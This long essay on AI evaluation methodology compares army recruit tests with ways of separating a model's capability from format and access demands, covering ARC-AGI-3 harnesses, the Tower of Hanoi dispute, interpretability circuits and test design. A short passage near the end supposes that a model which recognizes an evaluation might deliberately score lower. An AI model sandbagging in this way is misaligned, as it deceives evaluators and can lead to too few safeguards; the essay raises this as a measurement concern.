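ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, gives people and models almost no instructions. They play simple turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells. Players can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell, though each game uses only some of these controls. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The designers also left out letters, numbers, pictures of familiar objects and conventions such as green for "go."

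A model gets a brief message that begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." and explains how to submit a move. The first level of each game is meant as a tutorial, much as the Beta's easy maze got recruits started. In the game ls20, a player choosing moves at random would win the first level once in 355 tries. Later levels combine what the player has learned, and the designers tried to ensure that luck would almost never be enough.

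The foundation tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate games without giving them task-specific instructions. It paid them at least $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people solved each one, though a typical person might fail several.

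For each level, the human baseline *h* is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A model that takes *a* actions earns a score of

(*h* / *a*)²,

capped at 115%. If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 gets 25%. The foundation stops a model after five times the baseline, so the lowest score for completing a level is 4%, and a model that needs one action more gets zero. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last is worth five fifteenths. People who gave up on a level do not affect its baseline, so a model that matches the baseline has done as well as a typical finisher, which is better than a typical player.

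### Exploration as a new demand

Withholding the rules removes nearly all the reading, but it also requires the model to explore, which the Beta did not ask of recruits. The army's examiners mimed the instructions, so no recruit had to discover by trial and error that he was supposed to draw a line through the maze. A test closer to the Beta would let the model watch a recording of someone playing the first level.

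Whether exploration counts as an access demand depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. The foundation wants to measure exploration along with modeling how the game works, choosing a goal, and planning, so a player who never finds out what the keys do deserves a low score. An evaluator interested only in planning would supply the rules, because otherwise a good planner who explores badly would look like a bad planner. The score alone does not separate these abilities, but the recordings can help. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a review of 160 replays and the written reasoning of the two models, which scored only 0.43% and 0.18% respectively.

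In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Banwait (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro used up all its actions on objects that did nothing in a difficult level of the game ls20. When it was given a briefing on what each object was and how the game worked, it finished the level in 6 actions. Banwait concludes that the model could already plan and that faulty perception had held it back.

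The result is striking, but Banwait reports no repeated trials, and the briefing went beyond improving perception by giving the model information that no player could see on the screen. In 23 other games, Banwait's own software guessed each object's role from a single frame and was right only 6% to 50% of the time, depending on the role. A player has to move and see what happens to learn these roles. The briefing therefore saved the model from having to explore as well as interpret the picture, and the experiment cannot show which mattered more.

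A separate comparison on the first level of ls20 isolates perception better. The same model failed after 200 to 300 actions when it received the grid as 4,096 numbers, but needed 12 to 24 when it received a picture. This is the reverse of the ConceptARC results, perhaps because these grids are much larger. This comparison was also a single trial.

Programs that explored methodically did well on early versions of the games. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a method that tracks the states it has visited and tries the most promising parts of the screen first. The method clearly outperformed the best language models of the time. A small neural network that learned to predict which actions would change the screen won a 2025 preview competition with a score of 12.58%. So a program could make progress in these games with little understanding of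 them. Squaring the efficiency greatly lowers the scores of such searches, since a program that takes four times as many actions as people gets about 6%.

### Remembering the previous move

GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026. OpenAI found that much of the problem was the *harness*, the software that shows the model each frame and passes on its moves. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model still had its earlier moves and brief notes, but without the reasoning behind them it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

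OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes keeping the model's reasoning and summarizing old history instead of cutting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games, which are easier than the private ones, rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote only a sixth as much text, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026). With the new settings, it also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

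The Decoder reported ARC Prize's reply that it used the same setup for every company to keep the comparison fair. ARC Prize now publishes two scores, each from a different harness. The "standard" harness carries forward only the notes a model writes, while the "provider adapter" also preserves the model's private reasoning and summarizes long histories. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, gives both scores for different amounts of reasoning.

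| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning hardly mattered with the adapter but mattered a great deal with the standard harness, where the model did better with no private reasoning than with a little. A likely explanation is that a model with no private reasoning has to think in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. At the low reasoning setting, the model may have done its useful thinking in private and lost it before the next move.

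People remember what they were thinking from one key press to the next, so the adapter makes the comparison with them fairer in this respect. It also contains no information about the games. The foundation had earlier objected, with good reason, to harnesses built for particular games. With one such harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game, but on another it scored 0% with or without the harness.

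The standard harness is still useful for measuring how well a model can keep its own notes. The ranking of models depends on the score used. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives most of the latest figures, and ARC Prize lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, presumably with an adapter.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
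| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

When the benchmark came out in March, no leading model had reached 1%. GPT-6 Astra, run at maximum effort with the adapter, took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, so the need to explore no longer holds back the best models in games of this kind.

The two kinds of score are easy to mix up. Many reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and TNW admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage did so. Astra's figure came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. That is still about eight times Sol's score, but about 37 points of the apparent improvement came from changing the harness.

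### Knowing the answer and producing it

A test-taker who has worked out the answer still has to give it in the form the test requires. This step is *w* in the formula, and for the recruits it meant using a pencil. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, studied such demands in models that are now old. An evaluator can test whether a model knows that a sentence is grammatical by asking it, or by comparing the probability the model assigns to the sentence with the probability it assigns to an ungrammatical version. The second method doesn't require the model to understand a question or write a reply.

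Hu and Frank compared more and less demanding methods like these for grammar, word prediction and two kinds of reasoning. Models did worse with the more demanding methods, and the loss was largest for models with fewer parameters and less training. A demanding format could therefore make a small model look further behind a large one than it was. Hu and Frank drew the idea from research on children, who may have the knowledge being tested but fail because of how they have to use it. For the reasoning tasks, part of the gap between methods may have another cause, since choosing between two given answers can be easier than thinking of one.

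### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., 2025), a paper from Apple, set off a much larger argument about answer formats. The researchers gave models four kinds of puzzle that become harder as pieces are added. They compared reasoning models with ordinary ones, such as DeepSeek's R1 with its V3. The ordinary models did as well or better on easy puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. On the hardest puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. The researchers took this as evidence of a fundamental limitation.

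One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of discs, with the largest at the bottom, stands on one of three pegs. The solver must move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move *n* discs, one moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest, and then moves the others on top of it. If *M*(*n*) is the number of moves,

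*M*(*n*) = 2*M*(*n* − 1) + 1, with *M*(1) = 1,

which gives *M*(*n*) = 2*ⁿ* − 1. Three discs need 7 moves, ten need 1,023 and fifteen need 32,767. The models had to list every move.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, objected that the test confused reasoning with the ability to write out a long answer. If each move takes about ten tokens, the solution for fifteen discs takes about 328,000, but the models were limited to 64,000. A model that stopped early because the list would not fit scored the same as one that could not start the puzzle. When the critics asked instead for a short program that would print the moves, several models solved the puzzle for fifteen discs, though the program is a standard textbook exercise that a model could have memorized.

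The critics also argued that the length of a solution is a poor measure of difficulty. The rule for fifteen discs is the same as for three, but there are far more chances to make a mistake. A solver that gets each move right 99.99% of the time would list all the moves for ten discs correctly about 90% of the time (0.9999^1,023). With the same understanding of the puzzle, it would succeed at fifteen discs only about 4% of the time.

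Their strongest point concerned a puzzle in which pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat, under rules about who may be together. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution. The grading program counted every answer to these versions as a failure, so a model that correctly called the puzzle impossible would have failed.

The original paper has some good replies to the point about length. Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi had already collapsed at around ten discs, where the list of moves takes only about 10,000 tokens. As the puzzles got harder, the models eventually reasoned less, although they had room for more. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi did not help much either, so at least part of their trouble was carrying out a long procedure. Whether that skill counts as part of the capability depends on the purpose of the test. It does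 for a model that will update thousands of records in order, but much less for one that has to devise a method and can leave the execution to a program.

Later experiments supported both sides. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) let models solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, so that no single answer was long. The models still struggled at around eight discs. But when the researchers used only solvable river-crossing puzzles, models solved versions with more than 100 pairs.

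In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) went further and asked for one move at a time. Each request included the current position and the rule for choosing the next move, and several answers had to agree before the system accepted one. The system solved the twenty-disc puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The models did not have to discover the strategy, which the researchers had supplied, or keep track of a long list of moves.

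Later evidence has weakened the broader claim of a fundamental limit on reasoning. OpenAI points out that GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, when it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness that kept deleting its reasoning.

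## Where the comparison between recruits and AI models fails

The army's reason for giving some men a second test amounts to a short argument, and AI evaluators rely on it whenever they repeat a test in another format:

1. The test-taker has a capability that exists apart from any one format.
2. The second format calls on that same capability.
3. The second format does not add an equally heavy access demand of its own.
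4. Therefore, a higher score in the second format reveals capability that the first format hid.

Each step of this reasoning is plausible for a Polish recruit who fails the Alpha and does well on the Beta, but applying it to a language model raises objections that hardly arise for a person.

### Capability outside the test

Suppose a farmhand who cannot read scores zero on the Alpha. His neighbors have seen him repair a pump, plan a week's work and notice when a merchant shortchanges him. None of this required reading, so there was evidence of his reasoning from outside the test before he took it. The evidence is imperfect, since a man can be good with pumps and poor at the abstract problems that interested the army.

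A language model offers much less evidence of this kind. It learned most of what it does from text, and when it writes a program or plays a game, it still does so by producing tokens. Almost anything an evaluator might cite as its everyday competence is performance in another format that the model must also know how to use.

Psychologists who study infants and animals have a similar difficulty, because their subjects cannot explain what they know. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, recommends a distinction those psychologists took from linguistics, between *competence* (what a system knows) and *performance* (what it does when asked to show it). For example, babies stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats without support than at one in which it rests on a surface, which suggests that they know something about gravity. They still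 drop their toys, but perhaps only because they have poor control of their hands.

A change of method can also confirm that a competence is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, but this may be because of their vocal tracts. Researchers therefore taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. Firestone considers this better evidence than the failure to speak that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

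Firestone applies the same reasoning to image-recognition networks. One network labeled a meaningless pattern of bars and swirls "crossword puzzle," which no person would do unprompted. But the network had to choose from a fixed list of labels, and when people had to choose from a few of them, they agreed with the network more often than they would have by chance. In another case, nine networks were at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, and Firestone could find no difference in the testing conditions that would explain it. Those networks are now old, but the example shows that a machine can still do worse than people in a fair comparison.

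*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) avoids the word "knows," which may seem odd when applied to a machine, and defines competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. In one of its examples, a model had to decide whether jars or glow sticks were "too big" in a sentence about someone who needed larger jars. The model could repeat an internal computation before answering. Given the same question, the same model favored "jars" with few repetitions and "glow sticks," the correct answer, with more.

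Evaluators can interpret "ideal conditions" in this definition too broadly. With enough hints, almost any system will succeed at almost anything, and an evaluator who always blames failures on the conditions will never find that a model lacks a capability.

A dispute about letter puzzles shows how hard it can be to decide which help is fair. In one such puzzle, if ABC becomes ABE, MNO should become MNQ. Taylor Webb, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, and colleagues found that language models could match people on these puzzles. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then put the alphabet in a new order, and the models did worse. Lewis and Mitchell took this as a sign that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's team replied that the new version required counting positions in the alphabet, which the models could not do reliably without running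 a program. Millière and Rathkopf point out that people also have to keep count, but they can look back at the printed alphabet.

If Webb's explanation is right, a model given a tool for counting, but no help in finding the rule, should recover. A claim of hidden competence is credible to the extent that it names a specific obstacle and removing that obstacle raises the score. Without such a test, a low score leaves open whether the model has the competence. Millière and Rathkopf accept that successes and failures both count as evidence, and that later findings can overturn the conclusions drawn from either.

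### Whether language and thought come apart in models

The idea of a capability hidden behind a language barrier makes most sense if language and reasoning are separate. In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) distinguish two kinds of linguistic competence. *Formal linguistic competence* is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, such as choosing "are" in "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep." *Functional linguistic competence* is the ability to use language in the world, which also requires reasoning, knowledge and social understanding. They warn against assuming that a system good at language must be good at thinking, or that one bad at thinking must be bad at language.

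The evidence that reasoning can be separated from language comes from people. The brain areas that respond to sentences do not respond when people do arithmetic or logic. Some people with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all their language, can still play chess and solve arithmetic problems. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites three men who had severe difficulty with grammar after brain damage but could still carry out calculations.

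Mahowald and colleagues judged the models of the time to be close to people in formal competence in English but patchy in functional competence. That judgment is out of date, now that models have solved open problems in mathematics, but the distinction between formal and functional competence does not depend on it. However, Mahowald and colleagues also noted that people convey much of their reasoning and knowledge through language, so a model can learn these from text.

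*How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten, 2025) argues that language does far more than communicate thoughts. It cites deaf children who grew up without a conventional sign language and had trouble with spatial reasoning and with understanding other people's beliefs. Some people with aphasia also do worse on nonverbal reasoning tests, and may fail to see that cherries and bricks are alike in color. Lupyan and colleagues argue that even if separate parts of a model handle grammar and medical diagnosis, it would be a mistake to conclude that its ability to diagnose patients is independent of language. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) had made a similar point about people, arguing that separate mechanisms in an adult do not show that language and thought developed separately.

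A person can learn an ability through language without needing that language to use it. A man who learned arithmetic from an English schoolbook can add a column of figures without reading a word. An evaluator who compares two formats is concerned with how the model uses the ability now, so the model's training on text does not by itself invalidate the comparison.

Lupyan and colleagues' stronger objection is that models do many tasks better when they first write out their reasoning in words. A model may therefore need words to solve a picture puzzle even when the question contains none. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) cites work in which models reasoned through internal states without writing any words. So a model need not write its reasoning down, though those internal states might still depend on what it learned from language.

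### Looking inside the model

AI researchers can look inside a model to study how it solves a problem, which the army could not do with a recruit. They can search for a *circuit*, a small part of the network that is enough to do a particular task. To find one, they usually run the model on two nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and identify which parts of the network account for the difference.

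Early results were mixed. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) compared ten tasks in five models. Circuits for formal tasks (grammar and word meaning) overlapped little with circuits for functional tasks such as reasoning, but they also overlapped little with one another, so there was no single "language area." The separation was clearer when the researchers tested circuits on other tasks, as circuits for formal tasks did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones.

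*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) found a sharper division with 46 tasks and six larger models. For each task, the researchers disrupted the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most. Doing this for one language task lowered accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4% and on reasoning tasks by less than 0.5%. The older model GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, did not have separate groups of neurons for different kinds of reasoning. This makes it less likely that the division merely reflects differences in the tasks' vocabulary.

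These results support separating grammar from reasoning, which is a narrower claim than separating language from reasoning. The language tasks involved choices such as "man" or "men" after "Some customers know these." The researchers gave the model every reasoning problem as text, so it still had to read each one after they had disrupted those neurons. A man who loses his grasp of verb endings may still manage a written sum, but only if he can read it.

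### The same sum in digits and in words

Comparing two formats also requires that both test the same capability. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) tested this with sums written in two ways. The table shows the percentage of sums each model got right.

| Model | "2 * 1 + 3" | "two times one plus three" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.0 | 85.2 |
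| Qwen3-8B | 90.8 | 77.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 82.2 | 45.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 66.6 | 41.2 |

The circuits for the two versions were relatively similar. When a model only had to spell out the digits in words, without calculating, it used a different circuit for the same expression. The circuit therefore depended mainly on the task rather than on how the sum looked. The army lacked this kind of evidence when it treated the X-O series as a picture version of the number series.

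Every model scored 11 to 37 points lower when the arithmetic was written in words instead of digits. The models could apparently turn the words back into digits, with a score of 100%, but Kisako and colleagues graded only the first token of each answer. For "two times one plus three," a model that wrote "2" and misread the rest would still have got full marks. The models also had to answer "five" in one version and "5" in the other, so part of the loss may have come from writing the answer as a word, not from reading the problem.

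The overlap is smaller with pictures. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, gave three models tasks such as counting the bananas in a list of words or in an image. On average, the circuits for the text and image versions shared 18% of their components. Different components can do the same work, so the low overlap does not mean that the models used two unrelated abilities. The circuits still worked when the researchers swapped the parts that handled the question, or the parts that produced the answer, between the two versions. Swapping the parts that processed the list or the image did much more damage.

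They also found out why some of the image answers were wrong. As an image passed through the network's layers, its internal representation came to resemble that of the matching text, but too late for the model to make full use of it. Feeding the later representation back into an earlier layer closed about a third of the gap between images and text, without further training. The model had already extracted useful information from the picture but was failing to use it in time. This method cannot show whether the remaining two-thirds of the gap also came from a problem of access.

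Languages may work similarly. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) examines how models develop representations of concepts that do not depend on one language, but warns that more complex tasks, including reasoning, may work differently.

Whether two versions of a test measure the same capability can also depend on what the tester means to measure. Webb wrote puzzles like those in Raven's Progressive Matrices, but gave GPT-3 digits instead of shapes. Heaven (2023) reports in *Large language models aren't people* that Mitchell praised the study but objected that "solving digit matrices does not equate to solving Raven's problems." The digits are a fair substitute if the test is supposed to measure finding a rule, but they leave out part of the ability if it includes seeing the pattern in the shapes.

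### Human tests given to machines

Many reports of AI performance use tests that psychologists developed for people. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare this to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of zero would not mean that the robot was dead. Psychologists use answers from a particular human population to choose and score a test's items, so the scores may mean something else for a machine. Sühr and colleagues want researchers to test for measurement invariance between people and models before interpreting their scores the same way.

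An example from personality testing shows how a model can score like an ordinary person while ignoring the content of the questions. On a typical questionnaire, people rate their agreement with statements from 1 to 5, and the scoring reverses some items, so that agreeing with "I am quiet" lowers the score for extraversion. Suppose half the items are reversed and a model answers 4 every time. It scores 4 on the ordinary items and 6 − 4 = 2 on the reversed ones, for an average of 3. That is within the range of human averages in one reference sample, which ran from 2.89 to 3.66 depending on the trait.

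*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Reddy, 2025) calls human intelligence frameworks fundamentally incompatible with language models. The paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities such as reasoning and acquired knowledge. For each answer, a program checked whether it exactly matched the expected one, and an AI judge decided whether it was correct in substance. The two scores correlated at only 0.175, and on the knowledge questions every model got 100% from the program but between 25% and 62% from the judge.

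A scoring error is a much more likely explanation for this pattern than Reddy's, which treats it as proof that the theory does not fit machines. In the paper's example, a model gives a long, correct answer to a question about the capital of France and gets zero from the program and full marks from the judge, which is the reverse of the pattern it is meant to illustrate. GPT-4's figures are also inconsistent. It gave valid answers to 44.5% of the questions, or about 89 out of 200 if each of the four areas had 50, as the paper's numbers suggest. The judge gave it credit on at least 46 questions in two areas other than knowledge, which leaves at most 43 valid answers on knowledge, but the program marked all 50 correct.

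The IQ scores are no more convincing. Claude 3 Opus did slightly better than GPT-5 on average by both methods, yet Reddy gives it an IQ of 85 and GPT-5 an IQ of 100. Converting a score to an IQ requires the average and spread of human scores, and Reddy reports no human sample. Reddy also reports testing nine models, but the paper lists one of them twice and gives results for eight.

The evidence does support one finding, that GPT-5's score on the quantitative questions depended on the grader. The model got 97% from the judge and 28% from the program, probably because it wrote more than the bare answer. The answer format is an access demand that a better grading program could remove, so it is no reason to abandon human tests.

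Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* supports the other side. It analyzed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. In people, scores on different mental tests tend to correlate at 0.45 to 0.50, and a general factor accounts for 40 to 50% of the differences in scores. Among the models, the average correlation was 0.73 and the general factor accounted for 66%, so a model that did well on one test was likely to do well on another.

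This result is useful for choosing a model, but it does not show that models have general intelligence in the human sense. The sample ranged from tiny models to very large ones, and such a wide range tends to raise correlations, just as shoe size and vocabulary would correlate strongly in a group ranging from toddlers to adults. Size alone accounted for about 29% of the differences in general ability (the square of the 0.54 correlation), so training and other factors must also have mattered. All 12 tests used text, and none measured spatial ability. A model that read English badly would have done worse on every test, and the analysis would have counted its poor reading as part of the general factor, just as the analysis of the Beta could not detect trouble using a pencil.

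The scores did not fit the four groups of abilities that Ilić and Gignac had expected from a theory of human intelligence. Models' scores may therefore rise and fall together even if the abilities behind them are not organized as they are in people.

The case against using human tests on models is strong when someone reads a model's score as an IQ or a personality. It is weaker when an evaluator gives one model the same problem in two formats. "Qwen3-8B gets 91% of these sums right in digits and 77% in words" describes one model on one kind of problem, and interpreting it doesn't require human norms. Sühr and colleagues themselves accept that comparing models with people can be informative.

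### What a higher score requires

The army's argument also assumes that the second format does not have an equally heavy access demand. The Beta had some access demands, including the use of a pencil, and pictures have others for a model. This assumption matters most when the second score is low. Suppose a model would solve 90% of the problems it understood, but understands only 30% of the problems as text and 30% as images. It scores 0.3 × 0.9 = 27% both times. An evaluator who concluded that the model lacked the ability would be wrong, because the model failed to understand most of the problems in either format.

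If a test-taker scores higher on the second format, and both formats require the same capability to the same degree, then the second format must have improved access, even if it added new demands. For example, a recruit who is clumsy with a pencil but scores higher on the Beta than on the Alpha was helped more by not having to read English than he was hindered by the extra pencil work.

A higher score on the second format is evidence of hidden capability only if that format does not give unearned credit. Suppose a model can work out the answers to 40% of a set of open questions. If the evaluator adds four answer choices to each question and the model guesses at random on the other 60%, its expected score rises to 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 55%, even though the new format has revealed no hidden capability. A hint in a picture or a rule that happens to give correct answers could also raise the score.

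With such causes ruled out, the better score is a lower limit on the model's capability. In the formula *p* = *a* × *c*, access cannot exceed 1, so *c* is at least *p*. If a model solves 60% of the problems as images, its capability is at least 60%, and it might solve more in a format that nobody has tried.

### Retesting, training and tools

A recruit who took the Alpha twice remembered the first attempt. An evaluator can start an AI model from the same state every time, so nothing carries over between attempts. Models also do not get tired, so they can take very long tests. One test that Ilić and Gignac used had 10,042 questions.

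Repetition can reveal abilities that one attempt would miss. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem will probably fail on one attempt, but it is almost certain to succeed at least once in 1,000 independent attempts (1 − 0.99^1,000 is about 99.996%). Whether this counts as being able to solve the problem depends on who is using the model. Someone looking for a flaw in a computer system can test each suggestion and needs only one that works, while a patient who asks about a drug dose gets one answer and cannot tell whether it is correct. Repetition can also make luck look like ability, since a model guessing at random among four choices has about a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts.

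Once the army had taught a recruit to use a pencil, it could no longer test him as he was before the training. An evaluator can train a copy of a model on a test's format and keep the original for comparison. If the copy does much better after practicing on easy problems in that format, the original probably had trouble with the format. If the practice problems were as hard as those in the test, the copy may have learned the skill being tested. That result would still matter to a safety evaluator when outsiders can download the model and train it too.

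Models may also have encountered test items in training without the evaluator's knowledge. Heaven reports that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten programming problems posted online before 2021 and none of ten posted afterwards. Its training data ended in 2021, so it may have memorized the older ones. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises researchers to reword items from human tests and compare several versions, so that they do not mistake memorized answers for ability.

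Tools can make it unclear whose capability a test measures. A student who cannot multiply two long numbers mentally may be able to do it with pen and paper, and we still credit the student with knowing how to multiply. With a calculator, the student needs to know only which numbers to enter. Similarly, a model that writes a short program to count letters has shown that it can solve the problem with a computer. That is the relevant ability if its users will give it a computer, but a researcher learns little from it about whether the model can count unaided.

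A model may also recognize that it is taking a test. Gemini 3 matched digits with the colors used in ARC puzzles although its prompt did not mention ARC. Such recognition can raise a score because the model knows what kind of answer the puzzle requires. It could also lower the score if the model did worse on purpose when it detected an evaluation. A recruit who hoped to be sent home had a similar motive to fail. A second format helps only if the test-taker does not recognize it too, and evaluators can infer little about ability from two low scores if the test-taker was not trying.

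### Which mistake costs more

The army introduced the Beta because it feared overlooking capable men. A man wrongly graded D might spend the war digging ditches when he could have served as a sergeant. Overrating a man worried the army less, because his officers would soon see him at work and Yerkes's examiners could only make recommendations.

AI evaluators have reason to fear both scores that are too high and scores that are too low. A hospital that buys a model because of an inflated score may not notice its errors until they have harmed patients. For dangerous capabilities, such as finding ways to break into computer systems, a score that is too low is worse. If a model fails because the evaluator worded the task badly, the developer may release it with too few safeguards, and someone else may get it to do the task with better wording. Safety evaluators should therefore give most weight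 to the model's best result in any format, after ruling out luck and remembered answers.

A model's best result can mislead ordinary users who give it input in a different format. Suppose a model extracts the correct dose from 95% of typed prescriptions but only 60% of photographed ones. The difference shows that the model can usually interpret a prescription when it can read it, so the developer should work on its vision. But a pharmacist who photographs 1,000 prescriptions will get about 400 wrong doses, and typing them in would reduce that to about 50.

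## A test design that separates capability from access

Suppose a delivery company wants to know whether an AI model can find the shortest route between two places. An evaluator could show the model 100 street maps, mark a start and a finish on each, and count the right answers. If the count is low, the company will not know whether the model plans badly or misreads maps. Only other tasks can show which, and the evaluator should prepare them before seeing any scores.

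### Preparing the test

The evaluator starts by writing down the capability and how the company will use the score. Here the capability is finding the shortest route through one-way streets of known length. Reading a map is part of the job if dispatchers will send the model photographs of paper maps, but it is an access demand if the model will get its streets from a database. How the evaluator classifies map reading can affect which model ranks higher. *BenchBrowser* (2026) describes a way to check a benchmark against a user's stated purpose, and warns that differences in framing, scoring rules and scope can produce conflicting rankings.

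Next, the evaluator lists what each format requires besides planning. On a drawn map, the model has to read the letters at the junctions, the small numbers beside the streets and the arrowheads. A written list of streets requires none of this, but the model has to work out which streets connect, whereas a drawing makes the connections obvious. In both formats, it has to write the route as a series of letters.

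The evaluator then makes both versions from the same maps. One small map has four streets: A to B (2 km), B to D (5 km), A to C (4 km) and C to D (1 km). The shortest route from A to D goes through C and is 5 km long, while the route through B is 7 km. The drawing and the list contain the same streets, so they have the same answer.

A comparison between formats can be misleading if the items aren't matched. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) reports that a model got 47.2% of 561 text questions right and 71.3% of 136 questions with figures. The two sets contained different questions, and those with figures may have been easier, so the 24-point difference doesn't measure how much the figures helped the model.

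Each version also needs several wordings and answer formats. The evaluator might ask for "the shortest route" in one prompt and "the route with the fewest kilometers" in another, and accept either the letters or the total distance. The drawings should vary too. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, changing only the font of a problem shown as an image shifted accuracy by up to 47 percentage points, and handwriting lowered it the most. A test that used only one font could create or hide a gap in accuracy between text and images.

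Last, the evaluator prepares an *access check*, a short, separate test of whether the taker can perceive and understand the task materials. For the drawn maps, the evaluator shows the model each map without asking for a route and has it list every street with its direction and length. For the written lists, a question such as "Which streets leave C?" would be enough.

The check should concentrate on details that affect the answer. *Reading, Not Thinking* found a correlation of only 0.238 between how many words models misread in an image and how well they solved the problem in it, perhaps because a few crucial symbols mattered more than the rest. On the small map, misreading the length of one street by a few meters would not change the answer, but reversing the arrow between C and D would leave the model with only the route through B. If the model lists that street backwards and then answers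 A–B–D, it misread the map but planned correctly from what it read.

### How much of a gap misreading explains

Suppose two models each solve 90% of the maps when they are given as lists and 50% when they are given as drawings. In the access check, Model R transcribes 55% of the drawings correctly and Model S transcribes 95%. If misreading were the only problem with the drawings, each model's score on them would follow the earlier formula *a* × *c*, its share of correct transcriptions times its score on the lists.

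| | Model R | Model S |
|---|---|---|
| Solves from the list | 90% | 90% |
| Solves from the drawing | 50% | 50% |
| Transcribes the drawing correctly | 55% | 95% |
| Predicted score on drawings | 0.55 × 0.90 = 49.5% | 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% |

Misreading explains all of Model R's 40-point gap but only 4.5 points of Model S's, so something else must explain the remaining 35.5 points. Model R's developer should work on its vision, but the same work would hardly help Model S. A single total would hide this difference, because both models average 70% over the two formats. The evaluator should therefore report the separate scores before any total.

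Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, is a real case like Model S. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, it solved 93.6% of school mathematics problems given as text but only 30.7% of the same problems given as images. When it transcribed each image and then received the transcription as a new text problem, it solved 94.8%, so it could read the images well enough. The difference was in how much it wrote, with answers across the tests averaging 618 characters for text and 32 for images.

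Having the model solve its own transcription is more direct than multiplying two percentages, but transcribing can itself lower the score. GPT-5.2 solved 96.5% of the same problems directly from the images but only 68.2% from its own transcriptions. An evaluator who saw only the second figure would have thought the model read the images badly. Qwen3-VL-8B fell to 18.0% when it had to transcribe and solve a problem in one reply, so the transcription check should be run in a separate session.

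A model may also see something that it cannot put into words. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) reports on models that could draw certain concepts accurately but not describe them. If a model fails to transcribe a map, the evaluator could ask it which of several lists matches the map.

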